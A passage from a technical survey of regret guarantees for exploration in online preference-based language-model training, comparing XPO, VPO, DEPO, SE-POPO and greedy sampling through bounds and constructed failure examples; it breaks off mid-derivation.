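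With an optimistic objective, gradient training can teach the policy to avoid an answer nobody has judged. Suppose there are three answers, where A and B are known to have reward 0 and C has never been compared with anything. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, β is 0.1, and a uniform reference policy also serves as the calibration policy. An estimate of 1 for C gives $J^*=0.56$, an estimate of −1 gives 0.29, and an estimate of 0 gives 0. Maximising $J^*$ selects 1, and the policy would then try C. But gradient training that starts slightly below 0 moves the estimate towards −1, and the policy learns to avoid C. The XPO paper notes that the optimistic term makes the training objective non-convex, and that the optimisation probably gets harder as β shrinks.

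Li and Yan replace the fixed calibration policy with the current one. Their bonus lowers the probability of the responses the policy currently gives most often, which keeps pushing the policy towards new ones. Chen and colleagues agree that a fixed calibration policy can hinder exploration.

### A bonus from past comparisons

DEPO, the algorithm in *Data-dependent Exploration*, tries to repair a different mismatch. The theory defines the earlier bonuses as averages over fresh answers from a policy, whereas training has to estimate them from a limited stock of past comparisons. If a few unlucky comparisons make one kind of answer look bad, the policy soon stops giving it, and the mistake can survive for many rounds. DEPO therefore keeps track of which feature differences the past comparisons have covered, and uses

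$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\beta\,m_\pi(x,y,y')+b_t(x,y,y')\big)\Big]$$

as its bonus. The first term, $\beta\,m_\pi$, is the reward difference implied by the policy, as in DPO, and $b_t$ is the elliptical bonus $w\sqrt{\psi^\top V_t^{-1}\psi}$. The expectation is an optimistic estimate of how often the policy's answer would beat the other one. For features, DEPO averages the last-layer activations of a frozen language model over the answer and projects them at random onto 512 dimensions.

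DEPO's implementation loses much of the idea. Averaging over fresh answers takes time, so DEPO sums over stored pairs, where $b_t$ is a fixed number. Giving more probability to an uncertain kind of answer therefore no longer increases the bonus. Instead, $b_t$ only shifts the point at which the sigmoid is evaluated. This strengthens the push towards an answer only if $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is below $-b_t/2$, which requires the policy to already give the answer less probability than the reference policy does.

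That fits the aim of recovering answers that the policy dropped too early, but the effect looks tiny. DEPO rescales the bonus so that a typical $b_t$ stays near a constant, and the preferred constant is 0.02. At that value, the push is about 1% stronger when $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is −1. The theoretical bonus shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but the rescaling stops the typical bonus from doing so. It is therefore hard to attribute any practical advantage of DEPO to the mechanism in its proof.

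### Why regret can grow only logarithmically

In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) proved the first logarithmic regret bound for an optimistic learner with a KL penalty. Their learner receives numerical scores. Wu and colleagues extended the result to comparisons, and the proof below follows their algorithm. The proof assumes $N$ candidate reward functions with values between 0 and 1, one of which is the true reward.

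**Confidence set.** The learner fits $\hat r_t$ by maximum likelihood. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared errors of its reward differences on past pairs sum to at most about $w^2$ in every round, where $w^2$ is of order $\log(NT/\delta)$. The true reward therefore lies in a small set around the estimate. Write $\Delta_t=\hat r_t-r^*$ for the error. The definition of $U_t$ carries the bound over to any new pair:

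$$|\Delta_t(x,y)-\Delta_t(x,y')|\le b_t(x,y,y')=w\,U_t(x,y,y').$$

Let $c(x)$ be the average of $\Delta_t(x,y')$ over answers $y'$ from $\pi_t$, and let $B_t(x,y)$ be the average of $b_t(x,y,y')$ over the same answers. The error on $y$ differs from $c(x)$ by at most $B_t(x,y)$, so the reward $\tilde r_t=\hat r_t-c+B_t$ is never below the true reward and exceeds it by at most $2B_t$. The learner doesn't need to know $c(x)$, because a term that depends only on the prompt doesn't affect the Gibbs policy. In this proof, the current policy acts as the calibration policy.

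**Squared bonus.** The quadratic bound involves a policy $\pi_s$ that the learner can't sample from, and an estimate that never falls below the truth removes this obstacle. To see why, let $e=\tilde r_t-r^*\ge0$ be the overestimate. Along the path from the optimal policy to the learned one, for each prompt,

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}\big[e^2\big]=\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_s}\big(e^2,e\big)\ge0.$$

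The covariance can't be negative, since $e^2$ rises whenever $e$ does as long as $e$ is never negative. Each step along the path moves probability towards the most overrated answers, so the mean squared error peaks at the learned policy. The bound by Hong and colleagues then gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{t+1})\le\frac{\eta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{t+1}}\big[e^2\big]\le2\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{t+1},\;y'\sim\pi_t}\big[b_t(x,y,y')^2\big].$$

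This step fails when the estimated reward is too low. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B equally often, their true rewards are 1 and 0.8, and the estimate is correct for B but 0.5 for A. At η = 50, the learned policy gives A about three times in ten million. The estimate's mean squared error on that policy's answers is therefore almost zero, and the formula would limit the gap to 0.000002. The true gap is 0.2, and the learner will almost never sample A, which it would need to do to correct the estimate.

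**Sum over rounds.** Adding up the one-round bounds leaves the sum of squared bonuses. A concentration inequality replaces the average over possible pairs in each round with the pair the learner actually drew, at the cost of a constant factor and a logarithmic term. The eluder dimension $d$ is, by definition, the largest value that $\sum_t\min(1,U_t^2)$ can reach over any sequence of $T$ comparisons. Hence

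$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=O\big(\eta\,d\,\log(NT/\delta)\big).$$

For linear rewards with $k$ features, $d$ grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons $T$. Each comparison multiplies the determinant of $V_t$ by $1+\psi^\top V_t^{-1}\psi$, with $V_t$ taken before the update, so the determinant grows a lot when the feature difference $\psi$ points in a direction that earlier comparisons barely covered. But if no feature difference is longer than 1, the determinant can't exceed $(\lambda+T/k)^k$. Taking logarithms gives $d\le2k\log(1+T/(k\lambda))$. For a class that can assign any reward to any answer, $d$ is at least on the order of the number of answers, which is so large for text that the regret bound is useless.

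### The square-root bounds and their constants

The regret bound is logarithmic because the bound on the one-round gap is quadratic in the bonuses. Without the quadratic bound, we can only bound the same optimistic learner's one-round gap by twice the average bonus. Bonuses whose squares sum to $w^2d$ can sum to as much as $\sqrt{T w^2 d}$, so the regret bound grows like $\sqrt T$.

Which bound is smaller depends on how long training lasts. Consider a case with ten features, a million candidate reward functions, λ = 1, δ = 0.05 and η = 50, using Wu and colleagues' value of $4e\log(NT/\delta)$ for $w^2$. Ignoring the concentration step, the logarithmic bound on the average gap falls below 1, the full range of rewards, only after about 10 million comparisons. It falls below the $\sqrt T$ bound after about 345 million. These are worst-case figures, and the algorithm may do far better, but the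 logarithmic rate alone gives little reason to expect an advantage at the scale of real preference datasets.

| Algorithm | Source of the two answers | What the theorem bounds | Dependence on $T$ | Main constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Main policy and enhancer | Gap of the main policy | $1/\sqrt T$ | Number of features, slope of the sigmoid |
| VPO | Current policy for both | Regret | $\sqrt T$ | $\exp(2r_{\max}+r_{\max}/\beta)$ |
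| Li and Yan | Current and previous policy | Regret | $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$ | Polynomial |
| XPO | Current and reference policy | Gap of the best policy found | $1/\sqrt T$ | $e^{2R_{\max}}$, coverability |
| DEPO | Current policy and a sampler updated at intervals | Regret in win probability | $\sqrt T$ | $e^{O(S)}$, number of features |
| Wu and colleagues | Current and previous policy | Regret | $\log T$ times the eluder dimension | η |

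VPO has by far the largest constant. It includes the factor $\exp(2r_{\max}+r_{\max}/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ limits the length of the reward weights. With $r_{\max}=1$, this factor is about 20 at β = 1, 160,000 at β = 0.1 and $4\times10^{22}$ at β = 0.02. The theorem also sets the optimism weight α inversely proportional to this factor. With ten features, a million rounds and the reference policy as calibration policy, α is about $2\times10^{-21}$ at β = 0.02, which makes VPO practically identical to online DPO. The theorem therefore doesn't explain experimental results obtained with a larger α.

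Chen and colleagues link the exponential dependence on $r_{\max}/\beta$ to the fixed calibration policy. Li and Yan's version avoids this dependence but has a slightly worse regret exponent, 0.505 instead of 0.5 at β = 0.02. Their theorem covers a finite set of answers.

XPO's bound has no explicit factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ either. It depends instead on coverability, which measures how well a single distribution could cover the answers of every policy in the class. For one prompt, coverability is the sum, over all answers, of the highest probability that any policy in the class gives that answer. With two possible answers, it is at most 2 for any β. But if there are a million answers and the class contains a policy for each one that almost always gives it, coverability is nearly a million. Small values of β make such policies more likely, so β can still affect the bound indirectly. Coverability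 is hard to compute for a class of language models.

The proof of logarithmic regret doesn't apply to VPO and XPO. Its covariance argument requires an estimate that is at least as high as the true value for every answer, but the bonus in VPO and XPO only ensures that the estimate doesn't undervalue the best policy by much. The XPO paper suggests, however, that tighter bounds should be possible when β is large.

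DEPO's theorem measures regret by the probability of beating the sampler's answer, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Its exploration term is of order $e^{O(S)}k\sqrt T$ for $k$ features. A second version, $e^{O(S)}\sqrt{kT/\gamma}$ plus a term that doesn't grow with $T$, applies if the comparisons vary by at least γ in every feature direction. The paper presents this version as an improvement, but it can improve on the first only by constants and logarithmic factors. The paper assumes that no feature difference is longer than 1, so the variation over all $k$ directions adds up to at most 1. Therefore γ can't exceed $1/k$, and $\sqrt{kT/\gamma}$ is at least $k\sqrt T$.

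Counting both answers would roughly double Wu and colleagues' regret, because the second answer comes from the previous round's policy. XPO always draws its second answer from the reference policy, so those answers never improve, even if the learned policy does.

### What the proofs assume

All these guarantees require the learner's class to contain the correct target, which is the true reward function for Wu and colleagues and the optimal policy for XPO. If the class doesn't contain the true reward, the misfit term in the bound by Hong and colleagues eventually grows larger than any logarithmic term. The proofs also assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with bounded rewards. If preferences are cyclic, no true reward exists for the confidence set to contain.

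Exact optimisation is probably the assumption furthest from practice, because neural network training doesn't guarantee finding a global optimum. The confidence set requires finding the reward function with the highest likelihood in the whole class, and the bonus requires finding the pair of functions that disagree most. VPO and XPO avoid the second search but still need the global optimum of a non-convex objective. The example with the unjudged answer C shows what can happen when the learner reaches only a local optimum.

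Upper bounds alone can't show that one strategy is better than another, even if every assumption holds. A strategy with a regret bound of 1,000 may have less regret on every problem than one with a bound of 100, because the larger bound may be loose. In 2025 the logarithmic bound looked like evidence for optimism. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) then proved polylogarithmic regret (growth like a power of log T) for greedy sampling, with no explicit dependence on the eluder dimension. For reward classes with a large eluder dimension, greedy sampling may now have the better bound, although neither algorithm has changed. To show that optimism helps, one must find a problem on which a learner without a bonus provably does worse than the optimistic bound allows.

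## Constructed examples in which exploration fails

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* gives an example in which exploration fails for online DPO with greedy sampling. The example has no prompt and only two answers, A with reward 1 and B with reward 1/2. The reference policy gives A with probability $\varepsilon=e^{-1/(8\beta)}$ and B otherwise. The learner starts from the reference policy and draws both answers in each comparison from its current policy.

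### A good answer that never comes up

In most rounds, both answers are B. The DPO loss is then log 2 for every policy, so these rounds can't help the learner choose between its only two options, the reference policy and the optimal policy. In the proof, the learner keeps the reference policy until A appears. The chance of A appearing is about $2\varepsilon$ per round, so the average wait is about $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. The proposition states that, with constant probability (about 1/e in the proof), every policy during that many rounds has a gap of at least 1/8.

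| β | Reference probability of A | Rounds without progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.2% | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.19% | 259 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004% | about 134,000 |

The proof breaks the tie against the learner. If the tie went the other way, the learner would have the optimal policy after one round. Still, the choice matches how gradient training behaves, because identical answers produce a zero gradient and training that starts at the reference policy stays there. XPO's bonus penalises reference answers already drawn, so however small its weight, it breaks the tie in the learner's favour once a single B has been drawn.

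The gap of 1/8 is conservative. Switching from B to A gains 1/2 in reward and adds $\beta\log(1/\varepsilon)=1/8$ in penalty, so the true gap is about 3/8 when β is small. The gap would still be 1/8 if A were much rarer, with a reference probability of $e^{-3/(8\beta)}$. At β = 0.02, the average wait would then be about 70 million rounds instead of 259.

The exponential appears because the construction uses a rarer A for each smaller β. Lowering β doesn't make A any rarer under a fixed reference policy, but it does make rarer answers worth finding.

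Only the ratio of the reward difference to β matters here, so with a reward difference of 5 instead of 1/2, the wait at β = 0.1 is again about 134,000 rounds. The XPO paper uses β = 0.1 in its experiments, which is above the proposition's limit of about 0.087. A reward difference of 5 means that people prefer A to B 99.3% of the time, which is plausible if A is a correct solution to a maths problem and B is an incorrect one.

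In the unlucky runs, total regret reaches at least $e^{1/(8\beta)}/16$. Any regret bound for greedy sampling that covers this example must therefore contain a constant that is exponential in 1/β, even if the bound grows very slowly with the number of rounds.

### A bonus that leads to the wrong comparison

Li and Yan construct a problem in which the bonus causes the failure. Answer A has reward 1, while B and C have reward 0. The reference policy is uniform, so no answer is rare. VPO starts from the uniform policy and draws both answers in each comparison from its current policy. Its calibration policy gives A more than half the time. For simplicity, we assume it always gives A.

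1. With probability 4/9, neither answer in the first pair is A. The label then contains no information about A's reward.
2. The fit to the data doesn't depend on A's reward, so VPO's bonus alone determines the estimate of it. Since the calibration policy always gives A, the bonus is largest when A has the lowest possible reward, 0, and B or C has the highest, $r_{\max}$.
3. The Gibbs policy for this estimate gives A with probability at most $1/(2+e^{r_{\max}/\beta})$.
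4. The next pair almost certainly consists of B and C again, and the same thing happens.

VPO tries B and C because the size of their advantage over A is uncertain. But it compares them with each other, which does not reduce that uncertainty.

If $r_{\max}/\beta$ is at least 3, then for any positive weight on the bonus, the gap stays at or above 1/2 for $\tfrac12e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds with probability at least $4/(9e)$, or about 16%. With $r_{\max}=1$, that is about 11,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and $2.6\times10^{21}$ at β = 0.02. Over much shorter periods the probability is close to 4/9, so at β = 0.02 nearly half of all runs would fail for any feasible length of training. The actual gap is larger than 1/2 and approaches 1 as β shrinks.

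This result shows that any bound on VPO's regret that grows like $\sqrt T$ needs a constant of order at least $e^{r_{\max}/(2\beta)}$. A tighter proof might therefore halve the exponent in the theorem's factor of $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$, but it couldn't make the constant polynomial. The example also supports the XPO paper's warning about drawing both answers from the current policy.

The calibration policy is unusual because it gives the best answer most of the time, so it is far better than any policy VPO learns from it. The proof doesn't cover VPO calibrated with the uniform reference policy.

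### An opponent that always loses

An obvious remedy is to draw the second answer from the calibration policy, so that the comparison measures the difference used in the bonus. Li and Yan interpret XPO and SELM as doing this with the reference policy as the calibration policy. Their second construction shows how this can fail when the reference policy is poor.

In this example, answers A, B and C have rewards $r_{\max}$, $r_{\max}-2$ and 0. The reference policy gives A and B with probability $1/\kappa$ each, for some large κ, and C otherwise. There is a fair chance that the second answer is C in every one of the first κ or so rounds. Both A and B beat C nearly every time, and as long as neither has lost, the learner estimates both rewards as $r_{\max}$. Its policy then gives A and B equally often, although a person comparing the two would choose A 88% of the time.

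With $r_{\max}=10$, A loses to C about once in 22,000 comparisons, and B loses to C about once in 3,000. Distinguishing A from B by comparing each with C therefore takes thousands of comparisons, whereas comparing A and B directly would take only a few dozen.

The proposition guarantees, with probability at least 1/64, a gap of at least 0.01 for $\min\{\kappa,\tfrac12e^{r_{\max}}\}$ rounds, assuming β ≤ 1 and κ ≤ $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$. The bound is only 0.01 because it has to cover the extreme case in which the penalty nearly outweighs the reward for leaving C. If κ is well below its upper limit, the gap at β = 0.02 is about 0.99.

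This failure, unlike VPO's, depends on a wide reward range. At $r_{\max}=2$, the smallest value for which the construction makes sense, the guarantee covers fewer than four rounds. Papers that restrict rewards to between 0 and 1 exclude the problem by assumption.

### From three answers to a language model

Each proposition proves that one algorithm fails on one purpose-built problem, so any guarantee for that algorithm that covers all problems must include the exponential factor. The propositions don't show how often such problems arise in practice.

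The answers in these examples share no features, so comparing B with C can't teach the learner anything about A. Reward models for text, by contrast, use features that different answers share. If A is simply more detailed than B and C, and comparisons on other prompts have shown that people like detail, the learner can rate A highly before anyone has judged it. The examples are closer to reality when the good answer requires something that no sampled answer contains, such as a proof technique the model never uses. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* describes such a case when it argues that a model is unlikely to produce novel, correct proofs by chance.

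Training on many prompts also gives the learner more chances to sample the good answer. Suppose that answer is a type of behaviour that can appear on any prompt, with the reference probabilities in the table above. In one training iteration with 20,000 prompts, the size of the prompt sets in the XPO experiments, the expected number of pairs containing it is about 77 at β = 0.02 but only 0.15 at β = 0.01. Both penalties are realistic, yet the construction is harmless at the first and serious at the second, even for a learner that transfers what it learns perfectly between prompts.

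Both constructions by Li and Yan rely on exact optimisation. After a handful of comparisons, the estimated rewards jump to the ends of their allowed range, so VPO's policy almost never gives A again. A few gradient steps on a neural network would probably move the policy much less, so a real system might give A often enough to recover, although nobody has proved this for VPO.

### A calibration policy that follows the learner

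The algorithm that Li and Yan propose changes both the calibration policy and the source of the answers. Round $t$ goes as follows:

1. The learner draws one answer from the previous policy $\pi_{t-1}$ and one from the current policy $\pi_t$, and a person compares them.
2. It fits the reward by maximising the log-likelihood plus $\alpha_tJ^*(r)$, with $\pi_t$ as the calibration policy.
3. The Gibbs policy for this reward becomes $\pi_{t+1}$.

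The bonus favours answers that might be much better than those of $\pi_t$. In the next round, the learner compares an answer from $\pi_{t+1}$ with one from $\pi_t$, so the label gives evidence of whether the favoured answers are better. Since the opponent improves along with the learner, it doesn't keep losing every comparison.

If the current policy gives only B and C in the example on which VPO fails, the calibration policy never gives A. A high reward for A then raises $J^*$ without raising the calibration policy's average reward, so the learner sets A's reward to $r_{\max}$, and its next policy gives A at least about half the time. The opponent still comes from the old policy, so the person compares A with B or C, and the data begin to reflect A's true reward.

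The regret bound depends on how well the reference policy agrees with people. Li and Yan express this with two numbers, τ and κ. Whenever people prefer one answer to another by odds of at least τ to 1, the reference policy may give the worse answer at most κ times as often as the better one. Regret is then at most of order

$$\tau+\kappa^{\beta}\,T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)},$$

multiplied by a polynomial in the number of answers, $r_{\max}$ and $\log T$.

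At small β, even severe disagreement raises the bound only slightly. If κ is a million, $\kappa^\beta$ is 1.3 at β = 0.02, but a million at β = 1. By contrast, in the construction with the losing opponent, a learner that always draws one answer from the reference policy can have regret proportional to κ. In the two-answer example for online DPO, κ is about $e^{1/(8\beta)}$, so $\kappa^\beta$ is about 1.13 for every β, and the bound no longer contains the exponential wait.

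Li and Yan describe their regret as polynomial in all model parameters, which is true if τ and κ count as parameters. A reference policy that strongly disagrees with people can force a choice between a large κ and a large τ. Setting τ above $e^{r_{\max}}$ satisfies the condition for any reference policy, because no pair of answers has preference odds that high, but it puts a term exponential in $r_{\max}$ back into the bound. That term doesn't grow with $T$, apart from logarithmic factors.

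The exponent of $T$ rises from 1/2 at β = 0, which gives the usual $\sqrt T$, to 2/3 at β = 1, and approaches 1 as β grows. After a million rounds, the resulting power of $T$ is 7% larger than $\sqrt T$ at β = 0.02 and ten times as large at β = 1. This increase is surprising, because a strong penalty ought to make learning easier by keeping all reasonable policies close to the reference policy. Li and Yan attribute it to slower learning about human preferences when the policy stays close to the reference policy.

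They conjecture, without proof, that any algorithm without the exponential dependence must accept a slower rate of this kind. The logarithmic regret bound by Wu and colleagues for optimistic learning suggests that the conjecture is false in at least one important case. That bound assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and its constant grows only in proportion to 1/β. For a finite set of unrelated answers, the eluder dimension is roughly the number of answers times a logarithm. So for rewards in a fixed range, a learner can apparently avoid exponential dependence on 1/β and still have polylogarithmic regret. The conjecture could still be right about exponential dependence on the reward range.

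The theorem covers only a bandit without prompts, in which the learner chooses among a finite set of unrelated answers. For $M$ answers, the bound includes the term $r_{\max}M^2\sqrt{T\log T}$. With 100 answers, and ignoring the unknown constant, this term alone exceeds the trivial bound $r_{\max}T$ until $T$ reaches about two billion rounds. Text has an astronomical number of possible answers, so there the theorem supports the sampling rule only by analogy. Li and Yan leave the extension to prompts and the best possible rate to future work.

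### Exploring in win probability

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the range of the rewards, $R_{\max}$. Comparisons determine win probabilities, and converting an error in a win probability into an error in a reward difference requires dividing by the slope of the sigmoid. At a reward difference of 10, the slope is about 0.000045, so an error of 0.0001 in the win probability corresponds to an error of about 2 in the reward difference. Earlier proofs make this conversion in the worst case, which produces a factor exponential in $R_{\max}$.

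Their algorithm, SE-POPO, avoids most of the conversion by measuring progress in win probability. Its inner loop, POPO, draws one answer from the current policy and one from a fixed policy, the sampler. It replaces the value term in the optimistic objective with

$$G(r)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_r,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{sam}}}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\big],$$

which is how often the policy would beat the sampler if $r$ were the true reward. DEPO's bonus has the same form, with an uncertainty term added inside the sigmoid. Since people compare the policy's answers with the sampler's, the labels measure exactly the quantity in the bonus. For preference probabilities that are linear in $d$ features, POPO's regret in win probability over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{dT}$, up to logarithms, plus a term for the penalty. It has no factor that is exponential in $R_{\max}$.

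A policy can have a near-optimal win probability against a weak sampler and still fall short of the best reward. If the policy's answer has a reward 10 higher than the sampler's and the best answer has a reward 12 higher, their win probabilities differ by only 0.00004 despite the 2-point gap in reward. Against a stronger sampler, the shortfall in win probability limits the shortfall in reward. If the reward of the policy's answer is at most 1 higher than the sampler's, its shortfall in reward compared with the best answer is at most $20R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in win probability.

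SE-POPO therefore builds a strong sampler in stages. It starts with the reference policy as sampler, runs POPO, uses the resulting policy as the next sampler, and repeats this about $R_{\max}$ times. Suppose that each policy gives a single answer, the first sampler's answer has reward 0, and the best answer has reward 10. The best answer then beats the first sampler's almost every time. If POPO gets within 0.2 of that win probability, its policy wins at least 80% of the time, which requires a reward of at least 1.4. The next stage gains at least another 1.4. After about seven stages, the sampler is close to the best answer, and win probabilities again distinguish good answers from slightly better ones.

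The final theorem gives a policy within $g$ of the best reward after on the order of $dR_{\max}^7/g^2$ comparisons, up to logarithms and the size of the reward class. XPO's bound on the gap contains $e^{2R_{\max}}$, so the number of comparisons it requires grows like $e^{4R_{\max}}$. At $R_{\max}=5$, $R_{\max}^7$ is about 78,000 and $e^{4R_{\max}}$ is about 490 million, so the theorem's factor is much smaller but still far from a practical guarantee.

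POPO's bonus requires fresh answers from the policy being trained, which makes it slow to compute. The implementation keeps only the part that involves the sampler's answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{sam}}}\left[\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This lowers the probability of the sampler's answers, much as XPO's bonus lowers the probability of the reference policy's answers. The two versions differ by at most β/2 times a KL divergence, and POPO's guarantee still holds after the change, with a slightly larger penalty term. POPO's implementation therefore matches its proof more closely than DEPO's does, if β is small.

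### Which exponential factor each algorithm removes

| Algorithm | Exponential in $r_{\max}/\beta$ | Exponential in $r_{\max}$ | Coverage by the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Unavoidable in the two-answer example | No upper bound in the XPO paper | Can fail if the best answer is rare |
| VPO | Remains: $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ | Remains: $e^{2r_{\max}}$ | Largest ratio of calibration to reference probability, under a square root |
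| XPO | No explicit factor | Remains: $e^{2R_{\max}}$ | Coverability replaces it |
| Li and Yan | Removed | Removed, given moderate τ | $\kappa^\beta$ |
| SE-POPO | Removed, for β that shrinks with $T$ | Removed: $R_{\max}^7$ | Bounded KL divergence from the best policy to the reference policy |

Earlier guarantees for greedy methods depend on the largest ratio between the probability any policy assigns to an answer and the probability the reference policy assigns to it. This ratio can be exponential in 1/β. XPO avoids that factor in the two-answer example, but for a general class of policies, the XPO paper only guarantees that coverability is at most the same exponential.

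The coverage ratio in VPO's row comes from the regret bound in the monograph by Chen and colleagues.

SE-POPO's result concerns a different target, the gap in reward without the KL penalty. The theorem lets β shrink faster than $1/\sqrt T$, so β is below 0.001 when each stage has a million rounds. If β is fixed, POPO's bound on average regret cannot fall below β times the KL divergence from the best unpenalised policy to the reference policy. If the reference policy gives the best answer once in a million times, this divergence is 13.8, and at β = 0.02 the bound cannot fall below 0.28 in win probability.

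In the two-answer example for online DPO, the divergence is $1/(8\beta)$, so the floor is 1/8 however small β is. Even a policy that always gives B falls only 0.122 short in win probability, which is below the floor, so the guarantee doesn't rule it out. The algorithm would still do well. After one comparison of B with itself, its bonus favors the optimal policy, with a predicted win rate of 62% against the sampler, over the reference policy, with a predicted win rate of 50%.

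## Regret guarantees for sampling without an exploration bonus

In the two-answer example, online DPO with greedy sampling takes exponentially long to find a rare good answer. Greedy sampling still has logarithmic regret bounds. These bounds rely on the Gibbs policy assigning nonzero probability to every answer that the reference policy can give. A learner that underrates an answer will therefore still sample it occasionally and can then correct the mistake, although at small β this may practically never happen.

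### A floor under every probability

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factor $\exp(\eta\,r(x,y))$ in the Gibbs formula lies between 1 and $e^{\eta}$. The normaliser $Z(x)$ is the average of this factor under the reference policy, so it lies in the same range. Dividing one by the other gives

$$e^{-\eta}\le\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le e^{\eta}.$$

If the reference policy gives an answer once in 100 samples, the learner's policy gives it at least once in about 270 samples at η = 1, however badly the learner underrates it. This minimum falls to once in about 15,000 samples at η = 5 and once in $5\times10^{23}$ at η = 50.

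Without a KL penalty, the probability of sampling each answer has no positive lower bound, so a learner that has settled on the wrong answer may never sample the others. This is why greedy sampling has a bad reputation in ordinary bandit problems.

Each Gibbs policy is within a factor of $e^{\eta}$ of the reference policy, so the ratio between any two Gibbs policies is at most $e^{2\eta}$. Only answers that are very rare under the reference policy come close to that limit. For an answer that the reference policy gives half the time, the ratio is at most $e^{\eta}$.

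### Logarithmic regret from comparisons

In their 2025 paper, Wu and colleagues use this floor to analyse a learner that draws its first answer from the Gibbs policy of the current estimate and its second from the reference policy. For Bradley–Terry comparisons, their proof gives

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)\le4\eta\,e^{2\eta+1}\,d\,\log(NT/\delta),$$

where $d$ is the eluder dimension, $N$ the number of candidate reward functions and δ the probability that the bound fails. Regret grows with $T$ as slowly as it does in the optimistic algorithm's bound, and the learner avoids the expensive search for two reward functions that disagree. In exchange, the bound contains an exponential factor that the optimistic one lacks. The theorem as printed shows this factor as $e^{\eta}$, but the appendix arrives at $\eta e^{2\eta}$.

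The paper's main interest is the general preference model, which doesn't assume an underlying reward. The best policy is then the equilibrium of a game. Two policies each try to give the answer that wins the comparison, and each pays a KL penalty for leaving the reference policy. The equilibrium policy π satisfies

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y\text{ beats an answer from }\pi)\big).$$

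If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, and the reference policy is uniform, the equilibrium is uniform too. Win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the floor applies here as it does with rewards. A policy's gap is now the equilibrium value of 1/2 minus the policy's result, including penalties, against the opponent that does best against it.

Wu and colleagues prove the first logarithmic regret bound for this model. Its constant is much larger because an error in the estimated preferences changes both the learned policy and the opponent that best exploits it. The proof introduces a term of order $\eta^3e^{9\eta}$, and the constant is about 130,000 even at η = 1. They leave open whether greedy sampling needs exponential factors or they come from the method of proof.

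### Removing the eluder dimension

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* begins with a simpler kind of feedback, in which the learner gives one answer per round and receives a noisy score between 0 and 1. The learner fits its reward estimate by least squares and draws the next answer from the Gibbs policy. If the true reward is among the $N$ candidates, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)\le\eta+72\,\eta\,e^{2\eta}\,(1+\log T)\,\log\frac{2NT^3}{\delta},$$

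which is of order $\eta e^{2\eta}\log T\log(NT/\delta)$. The proof has three steps.

1. **From regret to squared error.** By the quadratic bound, the gap in round $t$ is at most $\eta S_t$. Here $S_t$ is the mean squared reward error under some Gibbs policy $\pi_s$ between the learned policy and the optimal one.
2. **From past policies to $\pi_s$.** A candidate that was badly wrong on the answers sampled so far would fit the scores worse than the true reward does. With high probability, the estimate's mean squared errors under the $t-1$ earlier policies therefore sum to at most $72\log(2NT^3/\delta)$. The policy $\pi_s$ gives each answer at most $e^{2\eta}$ times as often as any earlier policy did. Averaging over the earlier policies yields
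$$S_t\le\frac{72\,e^{2\eta}}{t-1}\,\log\frac{2NT^3}{\delta}.$$
3. **Sum over rounds.** The series $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{T-1}$ is at most $1+\log T$.

The 2025 proof bounds each round's error by the uncertainty of the newly sampled pairs, then uses the eluder dimension to bound how often a new pair can be uncertain. The 2026 proof instead uses the fact that every earlier sampling policy gave every answer some minimum probability, so an estimate with small errors under those policies must also have fairly small errors under any other Gibbs policy.

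The bound still depends on the complexity of the reward class through $\log N$. Suppose the class can assign any of ten reward levels to each of $M$ unrelated answers. Then $N=10^M$ and $\log N$ is about $2.3M$. The eluder dimension is also at least of order $M$, so removing it reduces the bound's growth from $M^2$ to $M$, which is still far too large for text.

### The same argument for comparisons

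For feedback given as comparisons, *When Greedy Sampling Explores* analyses the same algorithm as the 2025 paper. Under Bradley–Terry, the regret bound has the same order as for numerical scores. Under general preferences, $e^{3\eta}$ replaces $e^{2\eta}$ in the bound.

The proof for general preferences first bounds the gap by $2\eta e^{\eta}$ times the mean squared error in the win probability, for pairs with one answer from the learned policy and one from the reference policy. The learner samples exactly these pairs, so a version of the bound that keeps the eluder dimension needs no further conversion and has the constant $\eta e^{\eta}$, down from $\eta^3e^{9\eta}$. The version without the eluder dimension must convert errors under earlier policies into errors under the current one, which adds another factor of $e^{2\eta}$. The paper also cites a polylogarithmic bound for greedy sampling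 by Lee and colleagues (2026), but their assumptions about preferences and feature coverage differ too much for a direct comparison.

For Bradley–Terry comparisons, the exact formula for the gap gives a smaller constant than either paper states. Let $\Delta$ be the reward error. When the second answer comes from the reference policy, the mean squared error in the reward difference is at least $\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\Delta)$, wherever the first answer comes from, because the variances of two independent draws add up. By the upper half of the likelihood-ratio bound, the variance under any $\pi_s$ is at most $e^{\eta}$ times the variance under the reference policy. The gap is therefore at most

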